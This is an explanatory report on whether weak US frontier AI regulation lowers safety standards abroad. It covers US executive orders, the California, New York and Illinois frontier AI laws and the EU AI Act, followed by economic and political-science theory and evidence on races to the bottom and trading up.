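# Does weak AI regulation in the leading country lower safety standards abroad?

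## What is the question, and how are the leading AI companies regulated today?

Most frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) offer their models in many other countries, whose governments have to set rules for products that foreign companies design and build. The United States has no binding federal law on these models, but the European Union and a few American states do have binding laws. Economists and political scientists have debated the effects of such differences in regulation for decades, mostly for cars, chemicals and banks. The record for AI is much shorter.

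One prediction is that weak American regulation will lower safety standards abroad. If a minister in London or Seoul wants a strict AI law, local firms will object that their American rivals face no such rules, and American firms will warn that they may launch their products elsewhere first. The government will then weaken, delay or abandon the law.

The opposite prediction is that strict rules in foreign markets would raise American companies' safety standards, whatever Washington does. These companies want to sell in Europe, so they have to meet European rules, and once they do, they may find it cheaper to behave the same way everywhere.

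Both forces may instead be weak. Each jurisdiction would then keep the rules that its own politics produce, and companies would comply country by country, perhaps releasing a different version in a strict market or staying out of it. This lasting divergence gets less attention than the other two outcomes. More than one prediction could hold at once. A company could publish safety documents worldwide because Europe requires them in the same year that another country's parliament drops a liability bill for fear of losing investment.

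### Terms

A company's home country is where it has its headquarters and does its main development work. For OpenAI, that is the United States. A host country is a foreign country where the company sells or operates, such as France for OpenAI.

A host country's options depend on the kind of rule. A product standard is a rule about the thing on sale, such as a limit on a car's exhaust emissions, and an importing country can enforce it by refusing cars that exceed the limit. A process standard is a rule about how the thing is made, such as a limit on smoke from the car factory, and usually only the country where the factory stands can enforce it. AI rules do not fit neatly into these categories. A test that a model must pass before sale resembles a product standard, while a rule on how a developer guards an unreleased model resembles a process standard.

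In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules, or decline to strengthen them, because rivals' rules are weaker. For example, a finance ministry might shelve a higher capital requirement because banks in a competing city face a lower one. Declining to strengthen rules matters as much as weakening them, but it is harder to see because a law that nobody passed leaves little evidence. Bankers who opposed the higher requirement on these grounds would be making the level playing field argument, that a country's firms should not face stricter rules than their foreign rivals. They might also threaten regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest, such as by booking risky loans through an offshore branch.

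Trading up is the spread of stricter rules through trade, because exporters must meet them to sell in a large, strict market. A carmaker that has already fitted cleaner engines to sell in California has little reason to fight the same limit at home. The Brussels effect is trading up driven by the EU. It is de facto when firms voluntarily apply EU rules worldwide, as Apple did when it put the USB-C charging port that EU law was about to require on new iPhones everywhere. It is de jure when other governments copy the rules, as Brazil did when it modelled its 2018 data protection law on the EU's.

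"Safety standards" can also mean at least three things: foreign laws, international agreements (including the declarations that governments have signed at AI summits since 2023), and companies' own commitments, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 leading AI companies signed in May 2024. Any of these can become less strict without the others. A company can quickly rewrite its published safety policy while every law stays the same, and summit declarations can become less strict while the EU keeps its law. Evidence that one has declined is therefore weak evidence about the others.

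### The federal government: orders and a pledge

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers, and the Trump administration has mostly preferred that. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Executive orders direct federal agencies and cannot repeal state statutes. This one set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of federal money, particularly broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also ordered a 90-day review of state laws. The deadline passed in mid-March without a public report from the Commerce Department, and the order had invalidated no state law, as Chmura (2026) pointed out the following month in *US AI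 Framework and the Politics of Deregulation*. In March the White House also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws, but that request has no legal force.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the most detailed comparison of the American and European rules. It traces a partial change of mind in the White House to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The administration considered requiring developers to submit such models for government review before release, but on 2 June Trump instead signed an order setting up a voluntary framework. Under one clause, quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing,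 preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate models before public release.

The US government can take drastic action against AI companies. On 12 June, CSIS reports, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive restricted who could use the models but set no safety standards for building them.

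On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with AI executives at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies agreed to run "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised to name someone to oversee it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in what the White House had announced. The companies were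 already taking some of the steps or had already promised them, though the text leaves open the possibility of writing them into law later.

Some members of Congress have proposed replacing promises with legal duties. According to the law firm King & Spalding, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants to go further than the June order and make reporting and monitoring mandatory, through a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has proposed a single national standard. A group of Democrats has proposed the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block the December 2025 order and leave the states free to legislate. No federal frontier AI bill had become law by early December 2026. According to Duball, Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, and the Speaker of the House, Mike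 Johnson, has described consensus as "elusive".

### The states: publish a plan, then keep to it

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a much tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The text of SB 53, listed in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a crude measure of scale. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework describing how they handle ten matters, including how they decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do then, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must also publish a report with each new model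 and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

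The law requires a company to state its own rules, follow them, and not mislead anyone about them, but it does not set a minimum level of safety for models. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

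New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework and reporting duties are nearly identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act adds an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator and a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, but leaves out California's whistleblower protection. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds an annual audit by an independent auditor who may have no financial stake in the developer and whose fee may not depend on the result. The audits and the duty to publish a framework start only in January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

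| | In effect | Models covered | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Above 10^26 operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
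| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Varies with severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company whose models or systems reach users in the EU, wherever the company is based. American firms can hardly avoid it, since American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, according to figures cited in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026). Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the Act burdens American companies unfairly, but both sides of that dispute agree on its reach.

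One part of the Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts strict conditions on "high-risk" uses in fields like health care and policing. Another part, which affects frontier companies most directly, covers general-purpose models. Every provider of these models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and give the businesses that build on its model the information they need. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and EU officials can designate smaller ones. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice spells out how to do this. Of the 12 developers that have probably crossed the 10^25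 threshold, Nagrath counts seven American and one European.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The postponements the EU agreed in 2026 concern other parts of the Act. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

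The EU AI Act caps fines at 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI and at 3 percent for providers of general-purpose models. Sources disagree about the maximum because Nagrath gives the first figure and Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) gives the second. For a company with Microsoft's 2025 revenue of $281.7 billion, the 3 percent cap is about $8.5 billion.

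### Is "lightly regulated" fair?

AI regulation in the United States is weak at the federal level. Whether it is weak overall is less obvious once state laws are included, and the answer differs depending on whether we consider what the rules require or what happens to companies that ignore them.

On paper, the American states and the EU ask for many of the same things. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code and the Seoul commitments, and found four measures in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Morrison Foerster thinks California's SB 53 may apply to companies based elsewhere, because no clause limits it to developers based in the state. Several leading AI companies are based in California, so its officials are better placed than a foreign regulator to follow up on what happens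 inside them.

The EU still covers more. Its threshold for the strictest duties is a tenth of the American one, and its list of risks includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which no state frontier law covers. The gap in penalties is larger. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, about two minutes of revenue for a company of Microsoft's size. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that it was cut from $10 million before passage, and New York cut its own penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators in both states also dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills.

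US states have already influenced each other's AI rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois both ended up with versions of it. New York's version started out stricter but was weakened most of the way to California's level. Illinois then went further than both by adding audits. Within about a year, copying had moved state rules in both directions, with no foreign competition involved.

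American AI companies can also be sued under laws that aren't specific to AI. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI under California's computer fraud law, over a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is hard to say this early whether such suits will improve safety practices. Neither New York's nor Illinois's act lets private parties sue under it.

It is therefore about right to call the leading AI companies lightly regulated, rather than unregulated, as of December 2026. Only California's law is in force. It requires each company to follow whatever safety plan the company chose to write, and the fines are tiny. The law is also insecure, because the federal government has a task force whose job is to attack laws of this kind, and Congress could override all three state laws. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said that Congress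 and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

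## Why might one country's rules, weak or strict, spread abroad?

One country cannot legislate for another, so its rules spread only by giving somebody abroad a reason to act. Researchers describe five main channels. Firms' threats to relocate mostly spread weak rules, and firms that apply the strictest rule everywhere can spread only strict ones. Copying, trade threats and pressure from exporters can spread either kind.

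### Five channels

A firm that dislikes a new rule can threaten to move its factory, laboratory or legal home to a country without one. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes an argument by Debora Spar and David Yoffie that mobile firms are most likely to weaken rules under four conditions: their products or main inputs are much the same everywhere, costs differ widely between countries, leaving does not mean abandoning expensive investments, and moving costs little. Few industries meet all four, and the studies that Vogel and Kagan reviewed found that environmental rules had little effect on where firms located. But a government has to guess whether a firm means its threat, so even an empty one can lead a minister to shelve a rule that most voters want.

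Exporters can argue that a strict rule at home puts them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, without threatening to relocate. They want their own government to relax the rule, postpone it or exempt goods made for export. This argument is strongest against process standards, which raise costs only for factories at home. Exporters sometimes push for stricter rules at home instead. A firm that already meets a strict foreign rule loses little if its own government adopts the same one, and competitors that sell only at home then have to pay to comply as well.

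Governments also copy foreign rules without pressure from firms. A foreign law supplies ready wording, and firms already following it show that compliance is affordable. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, list this "blueprint" route as one of four by which they expected EU rules on AI to enter foreign law. The other three are EU promotion of its rules in international bodies, trade deals that include them, and the greater ease of adopting them where domestic firms already comply. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that most borrowing will be from the EU. Crum prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which countries facing the same uncertain problem keep their own rules, watch each other's results and borrow selectively. If that is right, countries could copy a permissive law that seems to do no harm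 as readily as a strict one.

Some governments threaten to withhold market access or another benefit unless a foreign country changes its law. Beth Simmons studied money laundering in a chapter that Vogel and Kagan introduce. A country that tolerates money laundering has no commercial reason to stop, but its laxity harms the big financial centres, so they press it through international institutions. Critics apply the word "coercion" more widely. ITIF, the think tank that published Nagrath's criticism of the AI Act, applies it to the EU's conditions for market access in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), but the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford reserves it for threats and sanctions in *Exporting Standards* (2014). By her definition, a firm that follows EU rules to keep its European customers is responding to an incentive, even if it does so reluctantly.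 Governments can also use threats to spread weak rules. According to Crum, the Trump administration has pushed back against the EU's enforcement of its digital laws, in the interests of American technology firms.

Finally, a firm can spread a strict rule abroad without any government's help, as in the de facto Brussels effect. Whether it does depends on its costs.

### A firm's choice

Suppose a firm sells 40 units in a strict market (q_s) and 60 in a lax one (q_l), and earns 10 on each unit (m) before compliance costs. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. Meeting the strict rule adds c to the cost of each unit. The firm can avoid that cost in the lax market by making a second version of the product, but this adds a fixed cost, F, for things like a separate production line and separate testing. The table gives the firm's profit from each of its three options under three sets of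 costs.

| | c = 2, F = 150 | c = 2, F = 50 | c = 9, F = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict version everywhere | **800** | 800 | 100 |
| Two versions | 770 | **870** | 340 |
| Leave the strict market | 600 | 600 | **600** |

Selling one strict version everywhere costs the firm less than making two if c·q_l, the cost of meeting the strict rule in the lax market, is below F, the cost of making a second version. With c = 2, c·q_l is 120 and F is 150, so the firm sells the strict version everywhere. If a second version costs only 50, the firm makes two, and the strict rule has no effect outside the strict market.

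Serving the strict market is profitable when m·q_s exceeds c·q_s plus the smaller of F and c·q_l. In the last column, the strict market brings in 400, but compliance there costs 360 and a second version costs another 300. Selling the strict version in the lax market instead of making a second version would cost even more (540), so the firm does better to leave the strict market.

The size of the strict market affects whether the firm stays in it, but not whether the firm sells one version everywhere. Doubling the number of European customers makes leaving more costly, but it doesn't change c·q_l, the cost of meeting the strict standard on lax-market sales, or F, the fixed cost of a second version. Growth in the lax market raises c·q_l. With c = 2 and F = 150, the firm switches to two versions once its lax-market sales pass 75 units.

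A product that is expensive to split into two versions spreads the strict rule abroad only if compliance itself is fairly cheap. With c = 5, for example, the firm stays in both markets with two versions if the second version costs 100, but abandons the strict market if it costs 300.

The model holds sales fixed, but Siegmann and Anderljung point out that customers elsewhere may take compliance with EU rules as a sign of quality. Some compliance costs also do not grow with sales. A firm that has already paid to test a design for the strict market saves nothing by selling an untested one in the lax market, so c is effectively zero and selling one version is the better choice. Siegmann and Anderljung also expect a second version of an AI product to be expensive where a rule forces "early forking", which means changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology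 in parallel.

### Two governments

A race to the bottom can happen even when governments care about safety. In the example below, two countries each choose a strict or a lax rule. The payoffs, again invented, combine the safety of a country's citizens with the earnings of its firms. Country A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

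If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up lax and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each government refuses goods that fail its own rule. Exporters in the lax country have to meet the strict rule to sell in the strict one, so they lose their cost advantage there. Firms in the strict country stop losing home customers to cheaper, less safe imports. If this changes the 4 and the 1 to 2.5 each, A gets 3 by being strict and 2.5 by being lax against a strict B. Against a lax B, it gets 2.5 by being strict and 2 by being lax. A does better by being strict in both cases, and so does B, so both countries choose strict rules and get 3.

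Both changes are necessary. If the lax country's payoff falls to 2.5 but the strict country still gets only 1, each government wants to match the other, and it is equally stable for both to be strict or both to be lax. A treaty could then help by assuring each side that the other will be strict. Genschel and Plümper, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarise, found such agreements more likely when a small group of countries gains from a common strict rule even if everyone else stays out. A European plan for a common tax on interest payments did not meet this condition, since it made sense only if many countries joined.

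Control over imports also has limits. An importing country cannot enforce many process standards abroad, so the payoffs for those standards stay at 4 and 1. A small country's import rules may have little effect on foreign exporters, who can sell elsewhere. For a large country, the original payoffs may be wrong. Simmons argues that powerful jurisdictions that adopt a rule in their own interest are unlikely to repeal it merely because others have not followed. Such a jurisdiction faces no dilemma if its payoff from being strict alone is above 2.

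### Vogel's case for trading up

The political scientist David Vogel made the best-known case that strict rules spread in *Trading Up* (1995), against critics who held that free trade invariably undermines national health, safety and environmental standards. In his account, foreign firms that have already adjusted to a large, rich and strict market want their own government to adopt similar rules, because they can then make more uniform products and because rivals that never exported will have to catch up. Environmental groups want the same rules for other reasons, and the two lobby together. Vogel called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both favoured bans on selling alcohol. The upward pull is called the "California effect", in contrast to the "Delaware effect", in which states compete by loosening their rules.

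Vogel and Kagan summarize the later research as four conditions that make the California effect more likely: the rules are product standards rather than process standards, the strict market is large relative to the lax one, changing standards costs little compared with the value of market access, and the country's main export market is significantly stricter than the country itself.

Canada illustrates the fourth condition. According to Hoberg and colleagues, European demand for chlorine-free paper pushed the Canadian industry to adopt expensive pollution controls and helped persuade British Columbia to tighten its rules. They considered Canada fortunate because its largest trading partner, the United States, had fairly strict standards. They wrote that the balance of pressures would be quite different if 80 percent of Canada's exports went to Mexico instead of 3 percent.

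Golub found good evidence within Europe for the difference between product and process rules. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark had strict product rules that kept out other members' goods, and the EU responded by setting common standards close to theirs. The strict countries had no such leverage over production processes, and the common standards for these often did little more than codify what most members already required. Fritz Scharpf had explained that they lacked it because steel from a dirty furnace, for example, is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so the buyer's country has nothing to test.

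But a process standard can still spread if the importer is willing to ban goods for how they were made. Sebastian Princen compared two such disputes. When the European Community (the EU's predecessor) moved against fur from countries that allowed leg-hold traps, Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States changed their trapping rules. When it banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States gave up an important export market rather than change its rules. Princen attributed the difference largely to cost, since changing how trappers worked was much cheaper than changing how ranchers raised cattle.

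Vogel's argument depends on the big, rich market having the strict rules. Miles Kahler pointed out that this is plausible for environmental and consumer rules but not for every field. He suggested that in finance and telecommunications, a rich country such as the United States may prefer lax rules, partly because of the influence of its own firms, and may export those instead. The same objection applies to AI, because the country with the most lenient national rules also has a very large market and is home to most leading developers. The theory of trading up therefore does not by itself predict whether standards abroad will be pushed up or down.

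### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU was setting rules for much of the world without treaties or anyone's cooperation. The 2014 article gives five conditions for this, some of which add to Vogel's account.

A large market is the most obvious reason one country's rules can spread abroad. Its influence on an exporter depends on how much of the exporter's business is there, so EU rules constrain a firm that makes half its sales in Europe far more than one that makes almost none there. A large market does little to spread a country's rules without regulatory capacity, which means expert staff, working institutions and the power to impose real penalties, including exclusion from the market. Bradford thought that several fast-growing Asian economies had the market size at the time but lacked this capacity. The EU lacks it in fields that its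 member states have kept for themselves, such as corporate taxation.

For its rules to spread abroad, a jurisdiction must also prefer strict ones, because a firm that meets the strictest standard automatically meets the rest. Bradford dates the EU's lead in consumer and environmental rules to the 1980s. Before then, the United States was stricter, and European firms adjusted to American standards. Where governments are strict about different things, a firm that sells one version of its product worldwide may meet a combination of rules that no single government required.

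The rules must also apply to something that cannot leave, which Bradford calls an "inelastic target". The main example is consumers. A company can move its factory out of Europe but not its European customers, so rules on what it sells them still apply. Capital is much more mobile. If the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could move their business to other financial centres. Many races to the bottom involve mobile targets like capital, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists arises because they study different kinds of rule.

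These four conditions let a jurisdiction control what foreign firms do in its own market. For its rules to spread further, the firm's product or conduct must also be "non-divisible", meaning that keeping different standards in different places is impossible or not worth the cost. The reason can be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead even though American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in only one country. The reason can also be technical, as when Google had difficulty separating European data from the rest, or economic, when c·q_l is below F. For example, some American farmers grow only the genetically modified crops that the EU has approved, because keeping two harvests apart from field to ship is expensive. DVDs and wages are divisible, because distributors sell different versions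 by region and a firm can pay each country's minimum wage.

Bradford and Vogel disagree about what happens to foreign law. Vogel argues that firms that comply with strict rules abroad lobby for similar rules at home, which then become stricter. Bradford finds that firms often follow EU rules worldwide while their own governments keep weaker ones, so the EU overrides foreign rules without prompting other governments to raise theirs. Where lobbying does succeed, the new law mostly requires what large exporters already do.

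Bradford goes too far in concluding that, when two equal powers disagree and the conditions hold, "the more stringent regulator prevails", because the conditions may not last. Non-divisibility can disappear as technology changes. Bradford concedes this about internet services, and firms facing a costly rule have good reason to look for a way to sell different versions in different markets. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the conditions to hold for parts of the EU's AI rules, while Crum thinks AI is a poor fit for the theory.

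### Tiebout, Cary and Winter

Bradford sets aside whether strict rules are good. An older tradition in economics holds that competition between governments helps answer that question. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that households show what they want from local government by moving. A town that charges high taxes for bad schools loses residents to towns that offer a better deal, and people with different tastes sort themselves into different towns. In his account, competition pushes governments to serve their residents well and produces a variety of policies rather than a single low standard. The argument depends on many towns, well-informed residents who can move easily, and no spillovers between towns.

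American company law is the longest-running test of this idea. A company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it is based, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware has been the dominant choice for over a century and collects substantial franchise taxes as a result. In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of leading a race to the bottom. He argued that because managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, a state that wants to attract companies will write laws that favour managers at shareholders' expense. Cary wanted federal minimum standards to stop this.

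Ralph Winter of Yale replied in 1977 that the accusation ignored investors. If Delaware's law let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then find it harder to raise money and would be easier for a hostile bidder to buy, and their managers could lose their jobs. Managers therefore have good reason to choose a state whose law protects shareholders, and competition between states should improve the law.

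Almost fifty years of research has not settled the matter. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, calls the evidence "almost necessarily inconclusive". Share prices rise by about 1 percent when companies announce a move to another state, which seems to support Winter, but shareholders have to approve these moves, so the figure leaves out companies whose managers avoid moving to a state that would protect shareholders better. Anderson and Manns compared mergers that moved companies' assets into Delaware with mergers that moved them out, and found no difference in returns. Delaware may also owe much of its position to habit. Lawyers and investors know its law, and each new case adds to the precedents. The two sides have moved closer together. Lucian Bebchuk, the leading modern critic, says managers will choose a law that harms shareholders only if the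 harm is not excessive, and prominent defenders accept that managers often choose rules that shield them from takeovers.

Kahan and Ehud Kamar argue that only Delaware has seriously competed for incorporations, because most states had little to gain and reform was politically awkward. Nevada is a partial exception. It raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003. It attracts some firms that want extremely lax law, and has about 6 to 7 percent of the companies that incorporate outside their home state. Bainbridge (2025), in *Is Delaware's Dominance Threatened?*, calls Nevada the most successful of Delaware's current challengers.

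Texas is also competing for Delaware's companies. Dell's shareholders voted in June 2026 to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas (Chowdhury, *Dell leaves Delaware, returns home to Texas*, 2026). Bainbridge concluded that the departures posed little serious threat to Delaware. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman largely agree but see new signs that its position is eroding, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has left and urged others to follow, and Delaware's share of new stock market listings appears to have fallen.

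Winter's reply is much weaker for safety rules than for company law. Investors can read a state's law before they buy shares and pay less if they dislike it. But people who live near a chemical plant, or whose hospital goes offline in a cyberattack that an AI model made possible, may never have bought anything from the company responsible, and some of them live in other countries. Tiebout's argument assumes there are no such spillovers.

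Delaware is also a poor model for the pessimists, because most safety rules are harder to escape than a state's corporate law. A company can change its legal home with a board recommendation, a shareholder vote and a merger with a subsidiary that exists mainly on paper, while the company's staff, factories and customers stay where they are. But a chemical company that reincorporated in Nevada would still have to meet European standards on everything it sold in Europe.

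## How do researchers test for a race to the bottom, and what do they find?

Researchers usually test the two steps of a race to the bottom separately. Economists have tracked trade and investment to see whether weak rules draw business away from places with stricter ones. Political scientists have done much of the research on whether governments then relax their own rules, using records of how American states enforce pollution laws and how countries treat trade unions. Both sets of records cover dozens of governments over many years, which is necessary for a statistical test.

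### The standard regression

Most studies of the second step share one equation, which Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, sets out for American states. In slightly different notation it is:

S_it = δ · Σ_j w_ij S_jt + β X_it + a_i + y_t + e_it

S_it is how strict government i is in year t. The sum is the weighted average strictness of its competitors that year, where w_ij is the weight on competitor j. X_it stands for other influences, such as income, unemployment and the party in power. The country (or state) effect, a_i, accounts for permanent differences between governments, the year effect, y_t, accounts for changes that affect all of them at once, and e_it is the unexplained remainder. The main coefficient, δ, measures how much a government changes its strictness when its competitors change theirs.

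Suppose a state has two rivals that score 8 and 4 for strictness, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their weighted average is 7. If the larger rival drops from 8 to 4, the average falls by 3 points to 4. With a δ of 0.4, the state lowers its own score by 1.2.

Researchers have to decide in advance which governments compete with each other, and their results can depend on that choice. Konisky treated states in the same economic region as competitors and gave the populous ones more weight. Other researchers weight countries by the size of their economies or by how similar their exports are.

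A positive δ shows only that standards move together. It can come from governments copying each other's improvements, which is a race to the top, as well as from a race to the bottom. To tell the two apart, researchers estimate the response separately for governments that are stricter than their competitors and for those that are laxer. In a race to the bottom, a government responds to laxer competitors, because it risks losing business to them, and ignores stricter ones. In a race to the top, it does the reverse.

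### Traps

Governments may change policy at the same time because they face the same shock. If a recession empties state budgets, every state may cut inspectors regardless of what its neighbours do. Year effects control for shocks that hit all states equally, but not for a slump in coal that hits only the mining states.

Year effects also cause trouble of their own, because a country's competitors include everybody except itself. Take three countries of equal size:

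| | Own score | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30 | 15 |
| Country B | 20 | 20 |
| Country C | 10 | 25 |

The strictest country has the laxest competitors on average, because that average leaves out its own high score. A regression with year effects compares countries within the same year, so it finds a negative relationship even if no government pays attention to the others. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati ran into this problem in their work on labour standards. With year effects, δ, the estimated response to other countries' standards, came out between −4.9 and −8.2, which makes no sense as a description of how governments behave. They used a steady time trend instead, but a trend cannot remove a temporary shock.

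Researchers also have to deal with reverse causation. If Ohio reacts to Indiana, Indiana probably reacts to Ohio, and a simple regression cannot separate the two effects. Researchers usually predict the competitors' strictness from their own characteristics, such as income and population density, and use only the predicted part. This works if Indiana's income affects Ohio's inspections solely by changing Indiana's inspections, which is a strong assumption for neighbours whose economies are linked.

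A law can improve on paper while its enforcement gets worse. In the labour data that Davies and Vadlamannati used, the correlation between a country's laws and its practices was only 0.20. Countries that had ratified two core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), on the right to organise and to bargain collectively, tended to have better laws and worse practices.

### Do weak rules attract business?

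*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) compared 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. The industries whose pollution control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. Levinson and Taylor attributed about 10 percent of the average industry's growth in trade to these costs. In an earlier version of the paper (2004), they put the share at more than half for the 20 industries most affected by regulation.

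They also explained why simpler comparisons tend to miss the effect. One reason is that an industry makes both clean and dirty products. If tighter rules push the dirtiest production abroad, the remaining firms have lower pollution costs on average, so regulation appears to cost the industry little even though it drove production away.

So costs shift some trade, at least between neighbours. Economists have not found clear evidence for the larger claim that freer trade concentrates dirty industries in the countries with the weakest rules. But officials can act on an exaggerated fear. Almost half of the senior state environmental officials Konisky surveyed thought enforcement was important when firms chose where to build.

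### American states

The federal government writes the main American pollution laws and leaves most of the enforcement to the states. In 2003, state agencies carried out 96 percent of the inspections under the Clean Water Act. A governor who wants to please a factory owner cannot relax the federal limit, but the state's agency can inspect the factory less often.

*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) examined how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws each year from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to enforcement in the states they compete with, whether those competitors were laxer or stricter. This is as much evidence for a race to the top as for a race to the bottom.

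Other researchers have reported one race without the other. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet measured strictness by what manufacturers spend on controlling pollution, and found that states followed stricter competitors but not laxer ones. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, studied the enforcement of surface mining rules and found instead that states adjusted only when they were stricter than their competitors.

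One possible explanation is that only vulnerable states race to the bottom, and averaging across all states hides this. Konisky tested this by separating out states with small, slow-growing or pollution-heavy economies and those whose industries could move most easily. Only the size of the economy made a difference, and the evidence for that was modest. In several cases, only the least vulnerable states responded.

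*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, a later study by Konisky and Woods, is less reassuring. It covers 35 years of surface mining and air pollution enforcement and reports the lopsided pattern that a race to the bottom requires. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. This is probably the best statistical evidence for a race to the bottom in American environmental policy, since it spans more than twice as many years as Konisky's earlier data. But it leaves out water and hazardous waste, and it concerns states that share a currency, a language and a federal minimum. Moving a business between them is much easier than moving it abroad.

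### Labour standards across countries

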